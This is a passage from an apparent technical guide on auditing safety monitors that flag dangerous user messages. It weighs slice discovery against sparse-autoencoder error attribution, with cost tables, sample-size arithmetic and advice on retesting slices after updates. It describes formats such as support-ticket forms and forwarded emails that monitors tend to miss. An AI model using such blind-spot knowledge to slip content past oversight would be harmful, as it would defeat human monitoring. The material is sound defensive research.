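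Steps 4 and 7 can give conflicting results. If the slice replicates but removing the property changes nothing, the property is probably correlated with the real cause, as the keys latent was in GPT-2. The company can still send those messages to a second check while the developer looks for the cause. If removing the property has an effect but the slice doesn't replicate, the monitor responds to the property, but usually too weakly to change its verdict.

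## What each approach costs and when it is worth it

Both tools need labelled failures and people's time, which usually cost much more than running the search. The table gives rough estimates for the company with the support-ticket problem, assuming 1,000 labelled dangerous messages of about 500 tokens each and one minute to read each message.

| Cost | Slice discovery | Error attribution |
|---|---|---|
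| Labelled failures | Needed | Needed |
| Access to the monitor | Its inputs and verdicts | The probe's weights and the activations it reads |
| Computing embeddings or activations | A few cents | A few minutes on one GPU |
| The SAE | None | Free if a public one fits, otherwise hundreds of dollars or more |
| Labelling latents | None | Under $5 for a shortlist of 20 |
| Reading the results | 3 hours for ten slices of 20 messages | 3 hours for 20 latents with ten messages each |

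### Training an SAE or using a public one

*Gemma Scope* (2024) calls SAEs expensive and difficult to train. It introduced a suite of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training the whole suite took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations. The average SAE took about 0.05% of GPT-3's compute, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars in rented GPU time. Engineers' time, storage and failed runs could easily cost more.

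A public SAE avoids this if it matches the model and layer that the probe reads. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five suites, including its own, which all cover every layer:

| Suite | Models | Text used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Proprietary |
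| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3, chat versions | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

The available SAEs often don't match the model being monitored. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release by the Qwen team, provides SAEs for seven models, but six of these are base models, and safety probes are normally used on chat models. Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent suggests that this mismatch matters, since further training on chat conversations improved the SAE probes.

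A public SAE can also leave out much of the activation. On encyclopedia text, the Llama Scope SAEs tested in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained. SAEs with four times as many latents explained only five to seven percentage points more than the smaller ones at the same layer. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B could well depend on the missing part, so the developer should calculate w·e, that part's contribution to the probe's score, before paying for anything else.

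Qwen-Scope was trained without extremely large activations, which are most common on the first token in two of the Qwen3 models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that when these were included, one SAE for Qwen3-8B reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess at their average. A developer whose probe averages over all tokens should therefore check the first token separately.

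An SAE can also reconstruct activations well and still have no latents specific to the risks of interest. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, trained several SAEs on one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and counted the latents specific to pornography, politics, violence or terror. An SAE with 200 active latents per token had 1,160 of them. One with 2,000 had none, though its reconstruction error was much smaller.

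### Labelling latents

Language models can label latents cheaply, but checking a label can cost more than writing it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates the cost of describing every latent in an SAE for GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the actual cost for some latents of Llama 3.2 1B. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same for Boltz-1, a model used in biology.

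| Task | Latents | Cost | Cost per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: write labels with GPT-4o-mini | 25,000 | $65 (estimate) | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-2: write labels with GPT-4o | 25,000 | $1,088 (estimate) | 4 cents |
| Llama: write labels with GPT-4.1 | 540 | $5 | 1 cent |
| Llama: score those labels | 540 | $45 | 8 cents |
| Boltz-1: judge whether latents are interpretable | 141 | $28.76 | 20 cents |

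*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests a more thorough method, in which an agent proposes a label, writes texts to test it and revises the label four times. With GPT-4o-mini, this cost 0.6 cents per latent, compared with 0.02 cents for a single attempt. The projected cost with GPT-5.4 is $124 per 1,000 latents, but the paper's projection for GPT-4o-mini is only a third of the measured cost.

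It isn't clear that the revisions are worth making. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four revised labels ranked first for about 79% of latents, close to the 80% expected if all five labels were equally good. With GPT-4o-mini, the original ranked first for 34% to 39% of latents, well above the 20% expected by chance. A developer with 20 latents to understand would probably learn more by reading the texts that activate them.

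Labelling fewer latents saves more. A developer with a linear probe can rank latents by how much they contribute to the gap between missed and caught messages, then label only the top 20. Weng and colleagues instead use a language model to remove one concept from a text, leaving the rest unchanged, and look for latents that are active on the original but not on the edited version. They also score labels on segments of text instead of single tokens, which cut the cost of scoring by 55%.

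Filtering can also discard useful latents. The Boltz-1 study kept only latents that reappeared in independently trained SAEs, which would reduce the cost of judging all 2,048 latents from about $420 to $43. But this filter kept only 9 of the 17 interpretable latents in the sample of 141. It also requires extra SAEs, which would probably cost more than the filter saves on a sample that small. For a monitor, the filter might remove the latents for surface form, which are often unstable and often responsible for its misses.

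### What it costs to confirm a milder blind spot

The support-ticket forms are easy to confirm because their miss rate is so extreme. A milder blind spot needs many more examples. To tell a miss rate p₁ in the slice from a miss rate p₂ elsewhere, the usual approximation for the number of dangerous messages in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For miss rates of 30% and 10%, n = 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 59.

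Suppose that the slice makes up 1% of dangerous messages, and that dangerous messages make up 0.1% of traffic. Only one message in 100,000 then belongs to the slice, so a random sample has to be enormous:

| Miss rate in the slice | Miss rate elsewhere | Needed per group | Random messages to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 59 | 5.9 million |
| 20% | 10% | 197 | 19.7 million |
| 15% | 10% | 683 | 68.3 million |

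One person labeling 5.9 million messages at one minute each would need almost 50 years of full-time work. A language model could label them for about $9,400 at the rate Yang and colleagues paid for SemSlicer's most expensive version. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless messages, somebody would have to separate about 59,000 harmless messages from the 5,900 dangerous ones.

The requirement of 59 messages assumes two groups of equal size. In a random sample, the other dangerous messages are 99 times as common, so their miss rate is known quite precisely and about 30 messages from the slice are enough. Finding them still means labelling three million messages. Testing several rules increases the requirement. With 20 rules and a p-value limit of 0.0025, it rises from 59 to about 112 for groups of equal size.

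Developers therefore look for members of the slice directly. Suppose the slice is forwarded emails, which make up 2% of traffic. Searching only those emails cuts the number of messages to label from 5.9 million to 118,000. A second filter for signs of danger might keep 80% of the dangerous emails and 5% of the harmless ones. The company would have to scan more traffic to make up for the dangerous emails the filter missed, but people would label only about 7,500 messages.

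The second filter can bias the result, because a plea too subtle for the monitor to detect may also be too subtle for the filter. If the filter keeps 60% of the emails that the monitor misses and 89% of those it catches, a true miss rate of 30% will appear to be about 22%. Labelling a sample of the rejected emails would hardly help, because only about 15 of the 140,000 are dangerous. A better check is to use two or three unrelated filters, such as keywords, embeddings and latents, and compare the resulting miss rates. The monitor's own score is the worst filter to use because it discards the misses.

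Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of retrieval with SAE latents by searching six collections of 10,000 texts for properties such as tone or style of reasoning. Latents matched or beat ordinary embeddings overall, most clearly on chat responses and similar data, which resemble the SAE's training text. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the latents returned a text that was repeating itself. Combining the two methods worked best. A language model judged which texts were relevant, and the test didn't involve safety data, so this is moderate evidence that latents would help find dangerous emails of one format.

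Synthetic examples take even less work to produce. A language model can write 59 dangerous emails in minutes, or turn real messages that the monitor caught into forwarded emails. But its examples may be more explicit or more uniform than what people send. Reflection AI's probe, for instance, did much better on synthetic attacks than on deployment data. Synthetic examples are good evidence that a format can cause misses, but the company needs real messages to estimate how many its monitor misses.

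### Which tool to try first

If the dataset already records attributes such as source, length and language, the developer should first tabulate errors by those attributes. This takes minutes and has the best record on real monitors, having found most of the published failures of probes for cyberattack requests. The other methods become useful for failures outside the recorded categories.

With a few dozen errors, people should read them all, mixed with a similar number of correct detections. No study has compared this with slice discovery on a safety monitor, so the argument for it is mainly that reading 50 misses takes under an hour. One result from Jiang and colleagues supports having a language model read them too. When GPT-5 read two collections and described the main difference, it scored 0.90 on film genres, compared with 0.75 for SAE latents, and 0.78 on tone, compared with 0.80 for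 the latents. GPT-5 also graded the answers, which may have helped it, but the results suggest that a small comparison between two sets doesn't need an SAE.

When the monitor's internals are closed, slice discovery on text embeddings is the natural choice. The evidence for it is moderate. Embeddings from a separate model did well in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on images, but nobody has published a test on a closed safety monitor with planted blind spots. The method costs a few cents, which is clearly worth it when there are thousands of errors. With only 50, it mainly serves as a check on what the readers found.

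Attribution takes little work for a linear probe at a layer that already has a good public SAE, but training a new SAE only to explain 50 misses is hard to justify. The decomposition is exact, so it correctly describes the probe's score. The evidence that attribution helps people find blind spots is weak, because no published study has tried it on a deployed monitor's misses.

A developer has a better reason to use latents when they suspect a fault in the training data, because they can compare latents across the whole dataset without waiting for the monitor to fail. Google DeepMind's team found an unwanted link between question marks and harmlessness this way. Jiang and colleagues found another link in the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt co-occurred with a latent for hope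 in the response, where the phrase "I hope it is correct" appeared. Tulu 3 also used the phrase when given new problems, especially those with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding problems.

A language model that read the same data did not find this pattern. These two faults were in real datasets, and they are better evidence than there is for using latents on a monitor's errors. But the DeepMind researchers thought they could have found the fault in their data without an SAE, and neither study tested whether correcting the data removed a blind spot.

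### Using slices and latents together

Slices naturally come first, to locate the failure, and latents second, to suggest its cause. Once the company knows that its monitor misses support-ticket forms, the developer can compare latents on matched pairs of forms and prose. This is much easier than searching all the latents for anything related to the 50 misses.

This second step is worth doing when different causes need different repairs and the repairs are slow or expensive. Suppose there are three possible causes, and each repair takes a week because it requires new data. Trying them in random order takes two weeks on average. If attribution ranks the right cause first in two cases out of three, and the developer tries the other two in random order when it doesn't, the average falls to a week and a half. The half week saved is well over the day that attribution takes.

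Often the second step, interpreting latents to find the cause of the misses, adds nothing. If the monitor misses messages in Spanish because its training data had almost none, a developer who has found that slice already knows to add Spanish examples. If the company plans to send every form to a second monitor, knowing the cause won't change the plan. Retraining a linear probe on stored activations takes seconds, so a developer who already has the data can try another layer and another rule for combining tokens faster than anyone can interpret the latents. The developer should use one set of forms to choose between the retrained probes and another to measure the chosen probe's performance.

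### What finding a blind spot is worth

The value of finding a blind spot depends on how many failures the repair prevents and what else it changes. Suppose the company handles 10 million messages a month, of which 10,000 are from users in danger, and 400 of those are support-ticket forms. The monitor misses 70% of these forms, or 280 a month. If a repair cut the miss rate to 10%, the monitor would catch 240 more a month.

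If the same repair raised the miss rate on the other 9,600 dangerous messages by 2.5 percentage points, it would add 240 misses and cancel the gain. This risk is realistic, since accuracy on unrelated images fell when Chen and colleagues repaired a single slice, and UNMASK's repair of a toxic-comment classifier slightly lowered overall accuracy while helping the worst group. A small test set can't rule out such a loss, because a rise from 2.3% to 4.8% is only 24 extra misses among 960 messages.

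False alarms also matter. If ordinary support tickets make up 2% of traffic, or 200,000 a month, each percentage point added to their false alarm rate produces 2,000 more alarms a month. The company might therefore prefer to leave the probe alone and send only the forms to a larger monitor, which costs more per form but doesn't change how other traffic is monitored.

### Which slices to retest after an update

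A confirmed slice stays useful after the repair because its messages can be used to test later versions. An update to the language model can change the monitor's performance on that slice even if the average improves. The developer should first correct any overall shift in scores by resetting the threshold, then measure the known slices again and repeat the search. Repeating the search takes little work with named attributes. Chen and colleagues note that HiBug2 has to list the combinations only once per dataset, and the developer then filters that list for each new model.

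In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which slices to retest when there isn't time for all of them. They used a benchmark of 500 tasks for AI agents that repair software. CASPER groups the tasks into slices by the old version's results and by signals from the agent's logs, such as how much of its effort went into testing. It then runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version and uses the changes in failure rate and signals to predict which slices got worse.

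| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different family of model | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Newer model of the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, some slices got worse while the average improved. These counts probably overstate the problem, because the slices had only 5 to 19 tasks and a single extra failure counted as getting worse. CASPER also forms slices that are almost entirely successes or almost entirely failures under the old version. If the old version solved every task in a slice, the new version can only match it or do worse, so ordinary variation between runs will make some of these slices look worse.

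In every test, CASPER ranked the slices better than a random order did. Its score, which reflects how early the worsened slices appear, was 8% to 34% higher with one task per slice and 37% to 46% higher with four. But running four tasks from each of the 52 slices means running 208 of the 500 tasks. Muse and colleagues also balanced the test so that half of the slices had got worse, which is more than most updates would cause.

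A company with a probe rarely needs to choose in this way, because it can run all its stored messages through the updated model and score them in minutes. Choosing matters more when the monitor is a large language model that reads long agent sessions, or when each slice needs newly labelled messages. CASPER's signals come from the steps an agent takes to repair software, so a developer would have to replace them, perhaps with the change in the monitor's score on a few messages from each slice. CASPER also ranks only slices that the developer already has, so a blind spot created by the update could go unnoticed without a new search.
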